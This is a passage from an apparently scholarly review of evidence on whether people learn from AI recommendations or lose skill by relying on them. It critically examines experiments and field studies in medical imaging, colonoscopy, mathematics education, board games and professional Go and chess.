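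The experiments may have given people too little practice to produce a lasting benefit. Althea's users had a single short session, and few people would learn to check claims reliably from one lesson with a human teacher either. Churina and colleagues suggest spreading the use of such a system over several sessions, asking people to work out the verdict again for themselves, and adding quizzes. A delayed test after several weeks of this practice would be more likely to detect any lasting learning from the AI.

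## Signs of learning while the AI is still present

In most workplaces, nobody takes the AI away to see what people can do without it, and most studies of AI-assisted decisions end with the AI still present. But people leave records as they work with an AI, such as their answers, timing and questions, and some of these might show whether they are learning. A useful sign would have to distinguish Ana, who thinks about each meal, from Ben, who copies every answer.

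### First answers and rising accuracy

The most direct sign is the answer a person gives before seeing any advice, which many experiments already collect. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) had participants make 50 predictions with AI advice and used their first answers to measure how often they switched to the AI's answer. If the cases come in random order and people's first answers are more accurate on the last ten than on the first ten, they have probably improved, whether because of the AI or through practice.

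However, someone who knows that advice is coming may answer carelessly, which would hide what they have learned. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) examined a related question, whether the way a study handles revisions changes people's first answers, and found no significant effect on their accuracy or speed. But the researcher deliberately chose an image task in which extra effort made little difference, so the result may not hold for tasks where effort matters more.

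Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice also changes the task, because people who have already thought about a case may respond differently to it. First answers therefore show what people learn when they have to commit to an answer first, which many workplaces don't require. Even then, people may not learn, as Gajos and Mamykina's second meal experiment showed.

An alternative is to withhold the advice occasionally. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), people made eight financial decisions, and in one group the AI gave no advice on two of them, chosen at random. The researchers were studying how this affected people's later acceptance of advice, but the same method could measure learning. If an office AI gave no advice on one case in 20, someone who handled 40 cases a day would give ten unaided answers in a five-day week. Where withholding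 advice could do harm, as in medicine, the software could instead show the advice only after the doctor had recorded an answer.

Rising accuracy in people's final answers is much weaker evidence of learning, because they may just be copying the AI more often. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and Ben is right 60% of the time on his own. If he copies a random 50% of its answers at the start and a random 90% by the end, his accuracy rises from 75% to 87%, although he has learned nothing about the task. Someone who copied every answer from the start would show no improvement, even if she had learned a lot from the AI's explanations.

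### Better rejection of wrong advice

Trainee doctors may reject more of an AI's wrong predictions over time without getting better at diagnosis. They may have become more suspicious of the AI and be rejecting more of its right predictions as well. They may also have learned when the AI fails, as Ben did with his dark photographs.

Researchers have to compare better rejection of wrong advice with an unaided test to find out whether it is a sign of learning. Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, did this with 100 online participants, who learned to tell four species of black bird apart. After seeing one example of each species, participants classified eight photographs alone. They then classified 16 more with an AI that was right on eight of them, answering once before seeing its advice and once after, and then another eight alone. The researchers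 defined learning as the number of correct answers on the last test minus the number on the first.

Half of the participants saw only the AI's answer. The others also saw pictures of the species it had named and similar pictures of another species. These examples had correct labels, so people could learn from them even when the AI was wrong. No participant found out which of their answers were right.

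The researchers measured reliance with the scheme that uses first answers, so the table below counts only cases where a participant's first answer was right and the advice that followed was wrong, or the reverse.

| | AI's answer only | Answer with example pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Average learning, out of 8 pictures | −0.19 | +0.63 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 65% | 75% |
| Right advice accepted | 58% | 66% |

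People who saw examples learned significantly more (p = .04), but neither reliance rate differed significantly between the groups. The p-value is close to the usual .05 threshold, and the analysis covers only 94 people. Schemmer and colleagues had excluded some participants, including one whose score fell by five and four who got nothing right on the first test. People who saw examples also took longer, an average of 12.6 minutes compared with 9, so the extra time may have contributed to the difference in learning.

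Across both groups, the correlation between learning and rejecting wrong advice was 0.18 (p = .07). With 94 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4. The correlation between learning and accepting right advice was 0.08 (p = .43).

These correlations are hard to interpret because eight pictures are too few to measure one person's learning. If everyone had a 55% chance of recognising each bird on both tests, luck alone would give the gains a standard deviation of about 2 pictures. The actual standard deviation was 1.9, so luck could explain nearly all the differences in how much individuals seemed to learn. The reliance rates are no more precise, since each is based on roughly four cases per person.

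In a statistical model that adjusted for the first test, people whose scores improved more also rejected significantly more wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that learning helps people judge when to rely on themselves. But among people with the same first score, those who improved most are those with the highest second score. Some of them may already have known more about birds than eight pictures could show. They would then reject more wrong advice and score higher on the second test without having learned anything in between.

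In separate analyses of the two groups, learning was significantly related to rejecting wrong advice only among people who saw no examples, and that group had not improved on average. The experiment is fair evidence that examples can teach people during AI-assisted work, but it does not show that an observer could recognise this learning from how people handle advice.

### Response time, confidence and self-reported understanding

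People usually get faster as they learn a task, but they also get faster when they start copying the AI. Slow answers are just as ambiguous. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, each additional 10 seconds was associated with a 2.2-point drop in the accuracy of first answers, even after the researcher controlled for the person and how unclear the image was, perhaps because people lingered over images they found confusing.

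Confidence is informative only in relation to accuracy. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) defines calibration as how well the two match. A well-calibrated person is right on about 70% of the answers in which she is 70% confident. One common measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

The researcher sorts a person's answers into groups by stated confidence. For each group, she calculates the gap between average accuracy and average confidence. She then averages these gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

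An AI can change people's confidence without changing what they know. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), 270 people predicted whether others earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI whose stated confidence averaged about 80%, then 40 alone again. Their confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's, and the shift could persist after the AI was gone. If Ben is right 60% of the time and his confidence rises from 62% to 75%, a supervisor may think he has learned, but his accuracy hasn't changed and his calibration is worse. Better calibration isn't proof of learning either, since someone who guesses between two answers and reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

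The timing of questions about confidence also matters. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who were more confident in themselves before a task gave more complete responses, but their self-confidence afterwards was unrelated to completeness. Advice may make it harder for people to tell how much of the result was their own work.

Asking people what they have learned runs into the same difficulty. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) cites research suggesting that people who rely on external systems may mistake the system's information for their own knowledge. Participants in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) misjudged how hard simple tasks would be without AI, which they would need to judge correctly to report how well they could manage alone. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You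 Wish They Did* (2026) argues that fluent answers feel like understanding, so students may give the highest ratings to the features that help them learn least. Asking people to explain a case in their own words avoids some of these problems, but only if they can't see the AI's explanation, which makes it an unaided test.

### What board-game players said to their assistant

Chatting with an assistant leaves a richer record than receiving a recommendation, because people write down part of their thinking. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* examined whether this record predicts how well people later perform the task alone. The larger of its two experiments used Othello, a two-player game in which players place discs on a 64-square board and capture each other's by trapping them. The player with more discs at the end wins.

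Participants took over games that were nearly finished. In the first game, 100 people had no AI, while 111 had an assistant based on GPT-5.5 and had to send it at least five messages. The researchers gave the assistant the best next move each time and told it to act as a coach, but allowed it to reveal the move on request. Everyone then played two games alone, from new positions that called for similar strategies.

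The assisted players led by nearly six discs in the first game (27.26 against 21.52), but by only 0.25 discs per game without the assistant (95% interval −0.58 to 1.09). Among the 97 assisted players who completed every game, those who scored higher in the assisted game tended to score lower afterwards (correlation −0.307), so selecting the best assisted players would have tended to favour people who played worse alone.

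Some of the negative correlation may have come from differences between the games. The assisted game used an expert puzzle and the later ones used beginner puzzles, so they may have required somewhat different skills. Among people who never had AI, those who found the best first move in the first game did no better in the later games. Attributing the negative correlation to the AI would require comparing it with the correlation between the same games in that group.

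The researchers sorted the players' messages by type and calculated how often each player used each type. A message counted as thinking aloud if the player shared some of their own reasoning, such as which square looked promising and why, and as requesting a solution if the player asked what to play.

| Share of a player's messages | Correlation with assisted score | Correlation with unaided score |
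|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | −0.05 | +0.36 |
| Requesting a solution | +0.38 | −0.22 |

One player's conversation lasted 68 seconds. It opened with "where?!", and the player then wrote "now?" four times. This player narrowly won the assisted game with 33 discs but averaged 24 when playing alone. Another player asked about general principles, such as whether edge squares are usually better than middle ones. That player lost the assisted game badly, with 19 discs, but then averaged 36 alone, which tied for the best result in the experiment. The same player also complained that the assistant had not been helpful.

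Other players' impressions were also misleading. Those who later scored at or above the median had rated their success in the assisted game lower than those who later scored below it (2.72 against 3.66 on a seven-point scale). After the unaided games, people who had used the assistant rated their success higher than people who had never had it, although they had not played reliably better.

The link between thinking aloud and unaided play is unlikely to be a fluke, because the researchers had first found it in a Connect Four experiment with 139 people. It also remained after they controlled for how much people wrote. Thinking aloud may help because a player who states her reasoning gives the assistant a chance to correct it. One participant insisted that the opponent could not take a corner, and learned from the reply that diagonal lines count.

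Nobody assigned people to think aloud, however, so the experiments don't show that it improved their play. People who study the board closely may both write about it more and learn more from any game. The researchers adjusted for self-rated skill, the quality of each person's first move, made without help, and confidence in that move. The correlation hardly changed, but these measures barely predicted later scores even among people without AI, so adjusting for them could not have changed it much. People who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages scored 1.78 discs more per unaided game than the no-AI group. That comparison is weak because it sets a self-selected group against an entire group, as did the comparison in the fraction trials between people who ignored the chatbot and everyone who had none.

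The researchers showed that a player's wording changes the help the AI gives. When they replayed moments from the conversations and replaced questions about a particular move with requests for the best one, the share of replies that gave the best move rose from 46% to 94%. To learn whether wording also affects later play, a researcher could ask a random half of players to explain their thinking before each question, then test everyone without the AI.

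### Checking the evidence as a sign of learning

Thinking aloud may matter because it shows that a person is working on the problem. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) builds a mathematical model around a more specific activity, called a check. The model applies to people who see an AI's verdict while judging whether evidence supports a claim. After each answer, they read a correct explanation from another source.

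One claim is that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who rarely exercise, but the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. A person checks this claim by asking whether the trial studied the kind of people the claim is about. The check counts as a sign of learning even if she reaches the wrong conclusion, but copying the correct verdict, that the evidence is insufficient, does not.

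In the model, whether people check depends partly on how reliable they think the AI is:

perceived reliability = (κρ₀ + m) / (κ + n)

Here ρ₀ is the reliability they were told to expect, n is the number of verdicts they have seen, and m is how many of those were right. The weight κ is how many observed verdicts the initial statement counts for. Suppose someone hears that the AI is right 80% of the time and gives this the weight of ten verdicts. After she sees 20 verdicts that are all right, her estimate is (8 + 20) / 30, or about 93%.

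The probability of a check is then:

q = T + (1 − T)h

T is 1 if people cannot do the task without a check, and 0 if copying the AI's verdict is enough. When copying is enough, people check with probability h, which falls as the AI seems more reliable or the check takes more effort, and rises with their confidence in their own judgment.

Each practised claim strengthens the person's memory of the relevant rule, in this case that a finding may not hold for people unlike those studied. At time t, the strength of the rule is:

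A(t) = ln[ e^β + Σ wⱼ(t − tⱼ)^(−dⱼ) ]

The starting strength is β, and the sum covers all the practised claims to which the rule applied. Practice at time tⱼ adds a memory trace that has weight wⱼ and fades at rate dⱼ. The weight is 1 if the person made a check and a much smaller number, ε, if she only read the explanation. A trace fades faster if the rule was already strong when she practised it, so memory lasts longer after spaced practice than after the same practice packed together. The stronger the rule is months later, the more likely she is to recognise that it applies and judge a new claim correctly.

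The model's most distinctive predictions concern doubt about the AI. It predicts that people who are told an AI sometimes makes errors will check more and judge better months later, even if it made none during practice. Seeing real errors should help more, because people then keep doubting the AI. Neither the warning nor the errors should make a difference when the task already requires a check, for example when it asks which change to the drink trial would alter the right answer. Trattner assumes that people learn the same amount from a check whatever prompted it, and he calls this the model's riskiest assumption.

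He simulated the model with 1,000 sets of parameter values and a test 90 days after practice. Simulated people checked 16% of claims when they believed the AI was always right, 40% when they had heard that it errs, and 57% when it did err. Compared with believing the AI was always right, hearing about errors raised later accuracy by a median of 2.4 percentage points, and encountering them raised it by 3.6. Requiring the check raised it by 5.8 points. Among those who believed the AI was always right, higher accuracy during practice went with lower accuracy 90 days later (a median correlation of −0.31). This resembles the Othello result but does not confirm it, because the simulation assumed that anyone who didn't check copied the AI's verdict.

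These numbers follow from the model's assumptions. The paper is an October 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it contains no data from people. The theory will also be hard to distinguish experimentally from its closest rival, the idea that doubt makes people check more thoroughly or read the explanation more carefully. Even if doubt doubled what people learn from each check and explanation, the simulated benefit on tasks that require a check would be only 0.9 points. Trattner estimates that ruling out a difference of 2 points would take about 530 people in each group, and ruling out 1 point about 2,100.

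If the theory is right, a record of people's checks would be a better sign of learning than their accuracy with the AI. But checks are hard to observe when people can answer by copying. Software could log whether someone opened the relevant part of the evidence before answering, or overrode a wrong verdict, but a person can look at a description of a trial without asking who took part in it. Trattner has proposed a way to infer checks from such records, but nobody has validated it yet. Validating it would require independent evidence of checking, such as recordings of people thinking aloud. Only a later test without the AI could show whether the people who checked more had also learned more.

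## Evidence from hospitals, schools and professional games

Studies of medical trainees who worked with an AI and then without it provide firmer evidence than Trattner's simulations. In two field experiments at a large teaching hospital in China, He et al. asked 576 trainees who were new to reading scans to judge whether a nodule, a small spot in the lung, was malignant or benign.

### Learning to read lung scans

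All 336 participants in the first experiment attended a one-hour lecture on lung disease and CT scans, followed by a 25-minute video workshop in which an instructor went through 10 real cases. They then classified 30 new scans and rated their confidence in each answer.

In one version of the workshop, an AI outlined the nodule on the scans in bright green and showed its estimated probability of malignancy and seven measurements, such as volume, location and composition. The other version covered the same cases without the AI. Half of the trainees from each workshop then had the AI for the 30 test scans, and half worked alone.

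Fifteen of the 30 test scans showed nodules that surgeons had removed and laboratories had confirmed as cancer. The other 15 showed nodules that had not changed significantly in three years. If a probability of 50% or more counts as "malignant", the AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans. The researchers warned trainees who had the AI that it could be wrong.

The last column of the table follows from the other two, because half of the scans were malignant.

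| AI in the workshop | AI at the test | Accuracy | Malignant scans recognised | Benign scans recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.8% | 79% | 57% |
| Yes | No | 71.0% | 75% | 67% |
| No | Yes | 75.5% | 71% | 80% |
| Yes | Yes | 81.3% | 83% | 79% |

The first two rows show how much trainees learned from the AI. Those who had seen it only in the workshop later classified 3.2 percentage points more scans correctly than those who had never seen it (95% interval 0.2 to 6.3). Having the AI at the test raised accuracy more, by 7.7 points after the ordinary workshop and 10.3 after the AI workshop. Both groups with the AI at the test still averaged below the 83.3% Ben would have scored by copying every prediction.

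Trainees from the AI workshop who worked alone were better at recognising benign nodules but, if anything, slightly worse at recognising malignant ones. A rough check using signal detection theory suggests that they were better at telling the two kinds apart, and had not just learned to say "malignant" less often. The group averages imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.97 without any AI and 1.11 after the AI workshop. The change in their tendency to say "malignant" accounts for less than 1 of the 3.2 points.

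He and colleagues do not say whether the instructor revealed the true diagnoses in the workshop, or whether trainees ever found out which of their test answers were right. If everyone learned the true diagnoses, the gain came from seeing the AI's display in addition to the answers. If nobody did, the AI's predictions were the closest thing to an answer key, and the comparison group had nothing similar.

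### Losing the AI halfway

The second experiment tested whether trainees would also learn from the AI while using it to make decisions. It had 240 new participants in three groups of 80, and the researchers compared the groups on the last 15 of the 30 scans, which everyone classified without help.

| Group | Accuracy on the last 15 scans |
|---|---|
| No AI at any point | 77.8% |
| Full AI display for the first 15 scans | 87.7% |
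| Reduced AI display in the workshop only | 82.4% |

People who used the AI for the first half and then lost access to it did 9.9 points better than people who practised alone (95% interval 6.0 to 13.8). They recognised more of the malignant scans, and their "malignant" diagnoses were also right more often, so a tendency to favour one answer cannot explain the gain. This is among the clearest evidence in this literature that people learn from recommendations during ordinary use.

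The figure of 87.7% is higher than the AI's accuracy over all 30 scans, but the last 15 scans may have been easier. The group that never had AI scored 10 points higher on them than the corresponding group in the first experiment scored on the full set. Practice and differences between the two samples may also have contributed to that gap, so the comparison with the group that practised alone is more reliable than the comparison with the AI.

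He and colleagues used the reduced display to test whether the first AI workshop had simply given trainees a list of features to look for. The display outlined the nodule and gave the probability of malignancy but left out the seven measurements. Trainees still learned without the measurements, scoring 4.7 points more than the group without AI (95% interval 0.7 to 8.6).

He and colleagues describe this effect as smaller than the effect of the full display in the first experiment, and suggest that removing the explanation may have weakened it. The effect on accuracy, however, was larger (4.7 points, against 3.2 in the first experiment). The two estimates come from different people and partly different scans, so they do not show that people learned more from less information, but they also give no reason to think the measurements helped.

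The trainees who used the AI on the first 15 scans also did better than those with the reduced workshop (87.7% against 82.4%). They had more information, saw more cases with the AI and had to commit to a diagnosis each time. Any of these could explain the difference.

### Which predictions trainees rejected

In the first experiment, among trainees who had the AI at the test, those who had attended the AI workshop accepted 84.5% of the AI's right predictions and rejected 65.5% of its wrong ones. Those who had attended the ordinary workshop accepted 77.2% and rejected 66.7%. The AI workshop thus improved assisted accuracy by making trainees more willing to accept good advice, with no sign that they got better at catching bad advice.

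He and colleagues conclude that the AI workshop taught people when to follow the AI and when to override it. If trainees had just become more trusting, they should also have accepted more of the wrong predictions, and they hardly did. But the AI was wrong on only five scans, and the interval for the change in how often trainees rejected wrong predictions runs from a 7.6-point drop to a 5.2-point rise. A 7.6-point drop would be about as large as the change for right predictions, so trainees may just have become more trusting overall. The test also treats each trainee's five answers as if they came from five different people, which makes the interval too narrow.

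A second analysis seems to provide stronger support, but it is weak evidence about how well trainees rejected bad advice. It counted a prediction as "malignant" only if the AI gave a probability of at least 95%. Scored this way, trainees from the AI workshop rejected 81.2% of wrong predictions, compared with 70.5% for the others. But this cutoff counts many of the AI's good predictions as errors. If the screen showed an 80% chance of cancer and the nodule was malignant, the analysis treats the AI as having predicted "benign" and a trainee who answered "malignant" as having overruled it. The cutoff raises the number of wrong predictions from five to 13, and at least eight of the 13 must be malignant scans to which the AI gave a probability between 50% and 95%.

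It would also help to know how trainees without AI did on the five scans the AI got wrong, but He and colleagues do not report this. If those trainees had classified 80% of the scans correctly, a rejection rate of 67% would mean that the AI had misled people. If they had classified only 50% correctly, people with the AI would have been unusually good at spotting its errors.

In the second experiment, trainees rejected 75.6% of the AI's wrong predictions during the first half and accepted 86.2% of the right ones, so their accuracy with the AI was at most about 86%. Their average accuracy did not fall when the AI was removed, whereas performance dropped sharply in the architecture and health-claims experiments. Easier scans may have helped the trainees.

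### Mistakes that many trainees share

Hospitals often ask for a second opinion, which is less useful if both doctors make the same mistakes. He et al. therefore measured how much trainees' errors overlapped within a group. For each scan a trainee got wrong, they counted how many others in the group also got it wrong, and the average of these counts was the trainee's score. If Ana misjudges two scans, and five others misjudged the first and six misjudged the second, her score is 5.5.

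In the first experiment, each group had 84 members, so the highest possible score was 83. The average score was 47.1 with no AI, 41.3 with AI in the workshop only, 25.7 with AI at the test only, and 21.2 with AI at both.

This index falls automatically when people make fewer mistakes, because fewer colleagues are then wrong about any given scan. Having the AI during the test reduced wrong answers by about a quarter but the index by almost half, so these trainees' mistakes were also more varied. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI for the first half had an index of 18.4 on the remaining scans, against 31.9 for those who never had it. The index was 42% lower and wrong answers were 45% lower, so fewer mistakes could account for the whole difference, with no increase in variety.

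The researchers also formed imaginary committees of three trainees who decide by majority vote. If pᵢ is the accuracy of member i and qᵢ is 1 − pᵢ, and the members err independently, the committee is right with probability:

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂q₃ + p₁q₂p₃ + q₁p₂p₃

If three people are each right 71% of the time and make their errors independently, their majority vote will be right about 80% of the time. Committees of trainees who had AI only in the workshop were right 73.3% of the time, because members tended to fail on the same scans. He and colleagues warn that training everyone with the same AI may make second opinions less valuable. The AI-trained committees still did better than committees of trainees who had never had AI (70.5%), so the shared errors reduced the benefit of the training but did not eliminate it.

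### Why trainees learned from these recommendations

In the meal experiments, Gajos and Mamykina did not detect more learning from a recommendation with an explanation than from minimal feedback. Several differences might explain the better result in the lung experiments, but none has been tested directly.

The first is the green outline. Someone examining a scan can hardly avoid seeing which part the AI has marked, whereas a reader can skip a sentence about carbohydrates. Heat maps also helped learners in the retina experiment by Mac Aodha and colleagues. However, both versions of the AI display in the lung experiments combined the outline with a probability, so it is unclear whether people learned from the outline or the probability.

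Motivation may also matter. He et al. stress that their participants had strong incentives, but only the top 3% received a prize of about $29. Knowing they would have to read scans as doctors was perhaps a better reason for them to pay attention. But most participants in the first meal experiment were volunteers who wanted to know how well they would do, and they still learned little from the AI.

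All the trainees attended the lecture, so it cannot by itself explain why one group learned more than another. But it may have given them the intuitions that, in Chen and colleagues' theory, people need in order to learn from a model's explanations. Someone who knows from a lecture what a suspicious nodule looks like can make more sense of an outline with "90%" beside it. To test this, a researcher would have to give the lecture to a random half of the trainees.

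The most convincing difference is what people had to learn. Every scan involved the same distinction, malignant or benign, so each of the 10 or 15 predictions people saw was another example of how the AI classified nodules. The task is therefore closer to the architecture experiment, where people learned from labels alone, than to the meal experiments, where each food fact came up in only one question with AI help.

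Part of the contrast may come from differences between the comparison groups. Everyone who practised without AI in the meal experiments got feedback, but the trainees who practised alone may not have. In that case, even an AI that is right five times out of six would give its users an advantage. He and colleagues suggest that the contrast arises because the scan stays in view and people must interpret it to reach a diagnosis, whereas a chatbot's text can be pasted in. But the pictures of the meals stayed in view too, and a trainee could have copied the AI's probabilities.

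The study covered only a limited period, so the benefit may not last. He and colleagues caution that it may not extend to experts. Experienced doctors have less to learn from an AI and may have more to lose.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) analysed records from four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the centres used the AI only on randomly chosen days.

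The 19 doctors were highly experienced and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In roughly three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI (145 of 648). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This detection rate depends on the patients as well as the doctors:

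detection rate = share of patients with an adenoma × share of those patients in whom the doctor finds one

If 45% of patients have an adenoma and doctors find one in 63% of those patients, the detection rate is about 28%. The rate would drop to about 22% if doctors' success fell to 50%, or if their success stayed at 63% but only 35.5% of new patients had an adenoma. The records contain only the detection rate, so researchers can't use them to determine which change caused the drop.

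The mix of patients changed after 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme and the centres used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found lower odds of detection after the centres introduced the AI (odds ratio 0.69, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.89). However, they could adjust only for what the clinics had recorded, and the reason for the examination was missing in more than a third of cases.

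The number of colonoscopies in the analysis also rose, from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. Doctors who examine nearly twice as many people may hurry or get tired, and so miss more growths without having lost any skill. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking for growths, which would have helped show whether they were hurrying.

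In the examinations with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the rate before the AI arrived, though not significantly so after adjustment. Since AI should help doctors find more adenomas, a lower rate is surprising, and the figures fit two explanations. The patients or working conditions may have changed, or, as Budzyń and colleagues prefer, exposure to AI may have weakened the doctors' own skills, with the AI making up only part of the loss. If they are right, randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because they compare it with doctors whose skills have declined.

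Rates fell most at the centres that had started highest. One of them fell by 12.1 points from 39.7%. The researchers mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain why some centres fell more than others, but it is a weaker explanation for the overall fall unless all four centres introduced the AI after a few exceptionally good months.

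Even if the doctors did perform worse, they may not have lost skill. They were switching between days with the AI and days without it, and may have come to expect a marker on the screen. In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may give more attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They call this skill reallocation and say the study shows it is already happening, but the study did not measure any skill that might have improved. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe the study as a way to generate hypotheses and call for rigorous trials. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

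In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report a newer Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, while it was available and after it was completely removed. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

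| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases. For experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland may have been temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days.

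The less experienced doctors appear to have kept more than half of their improvement almost entirely because the mix of doctors doing the work changed. Three of the seven did few colonoscopies in the last phase, and all three had below-average rates from the start. If every doctor had kept exactly the same rate as before the AI, the group's rate would still have risen from 31.9% to 35.8%, and a hospital that looked only at its totals would have attributed that rise to the AI. Adjusted for which doctor did each examination, the odds ratio is 1.03.

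The Norwegian trial had no group that went without AI throughout, so opposing changes could have cancelled each other out. The less experienced doctors did their last-phase colonoscopies an average of 17 months after their first-phase ones. They would normally have improved over that time, which could hide a loss of skill caused by the AI.

Pedersen and colleagues see the same problem in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found that detection without AI did not decline after a clinic introduced AI. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that study a reassuring signal, but the lack of a comparison group makes it less reassuring.

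Researchers could remove much of this uncertainty by asking doctors to find growths in the same recorded examinations before and after a period with AI. This would keep the patients the same and control the workload. Doctors at clinics without AI could take the same test to show how much performance changes without it. The test would not measure how well doctors handle the camera, and doctors may concentrate harder in a test than at the end of a long day, so researchers would still need the clinics' ordinary records.

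### Mathematics after the release of ChatGPT

School records have the same weakness, because students, courses and habits change from year to year. To address this, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of problem on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. Students can copy a word problem into a chatbot in seconds, but it is harder to get help with a problem that requires them to read a graph and move parts of it on the screen. Anything that affects both kinds equally, such as a weaker year group, does not bias the comparison.

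The researchers examined 3.2 million records of students working on problems between 2015 and 2025. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the time college students spent on word problems fell steadily relative to the time they spent on graph problems, by 26.9% over eleven quarters. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change among fifth-graders. In a separate set of college placement tests, students also got faster at word problems when nobody supervised them, but not when they had a proctor. If students had simply become more efficient, they should have got faster under supervision too.

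To see whether students also knew less, the researchers analysed 6,698 answers to supervised questions about earlier material. The platform normally picks questions to suit each student, so they used only extra questions that it assigns independently of how the student is doing. Their model was:

log-odds of a correct answer = δⱼ + τ_q + β × (word problemⱼ × quarters since ChatGPT)

δⱼ accounts for the difficulty of question j, and τ_q for anything that affected all questions in quarter q. β measures how results on word problems changed compared with graph problems. The estimate was −0.026 per quarter, which adds up to 25% lower odds of a correct answer after eleven quarters (95% interval 2% to 44%). A student who would have had a 60% chance of answering correctly would instead have about a 53% chance.

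In unsupervised tests, students' odds of solving word problems rose by 85%. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use is likely to produce both this rise and the fall in supervised tests. The rise is strong evidence that students use AI during unsupervised tests, but weaker evidence about why supervised results fell, because the two changes need not have the same cause. For example, if students had become worse at reading, they would do worse on supervised word problems, while a chatbot could still answer the unsupervised ones.

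Nobody recorded which students used AI, and the learning times and test answers come from separate data. The records therefore can't show whether the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later forgot the material. The supervised result fits the school experiment by Bastani and colleagues, who controlled which students had a chatbot, so they could attribute the lower grades to it. The ALEKS records suggest something similar may be happening on a much larger scale.

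### An accounting firm and professional players

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm whose staff had relied for years on a program's automated functions. When the firm stopped using the program, employees discovered that they no longer understood work for which they were still responsible. The paper attributes this loss to a gradual process in which people who trusted the program paid less attention to the task, and neither they nor their managers noticed it happening.

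A case study like this is useful for showing how a problem can stay hidden while the software works. It cannot show how much skill anyone lost, because nobody had tested the staff before they began to depend on the program. People who joined later may never have learned the task, rather than learning it and then losing the skill. The program also automated the accounting itself, so the case is better evidence about handing over work than about learning from recommendations.

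Professional Go and chess have much better records. Players may train with a computer but compete without one, so each official game tests them unaided, and the moves are preserved. In *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared professional Go players' moves before and after a program stronger than any human became publicly available. By the program's own evaluation, the moves improved, especially early in the game, and younger players improved more.

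The difficulty of Go positions, unlike that of hospital cases, doesn't depend on changes to a waiting list, and players have good reason to try hard in official games. But the records do not show what kind of learning took place. Players can memorise the program's favourite openings, which would improve their early moves but not their play in unfamiliar positions. And because the program rates the moves, a player who imitates its style scores well even where another move is just as good. The same problem affected the attempt to teach grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas.

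In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) studied an earlier generation of chess computers, which became available to players in different places at different times. They found that the computers could partly replace human training partners for players who had few. Those players practised by choosing their own moves against an opponent, whereas a doctor who watches a screen for markers gets much less practice at the part of the job the AI has taken over.
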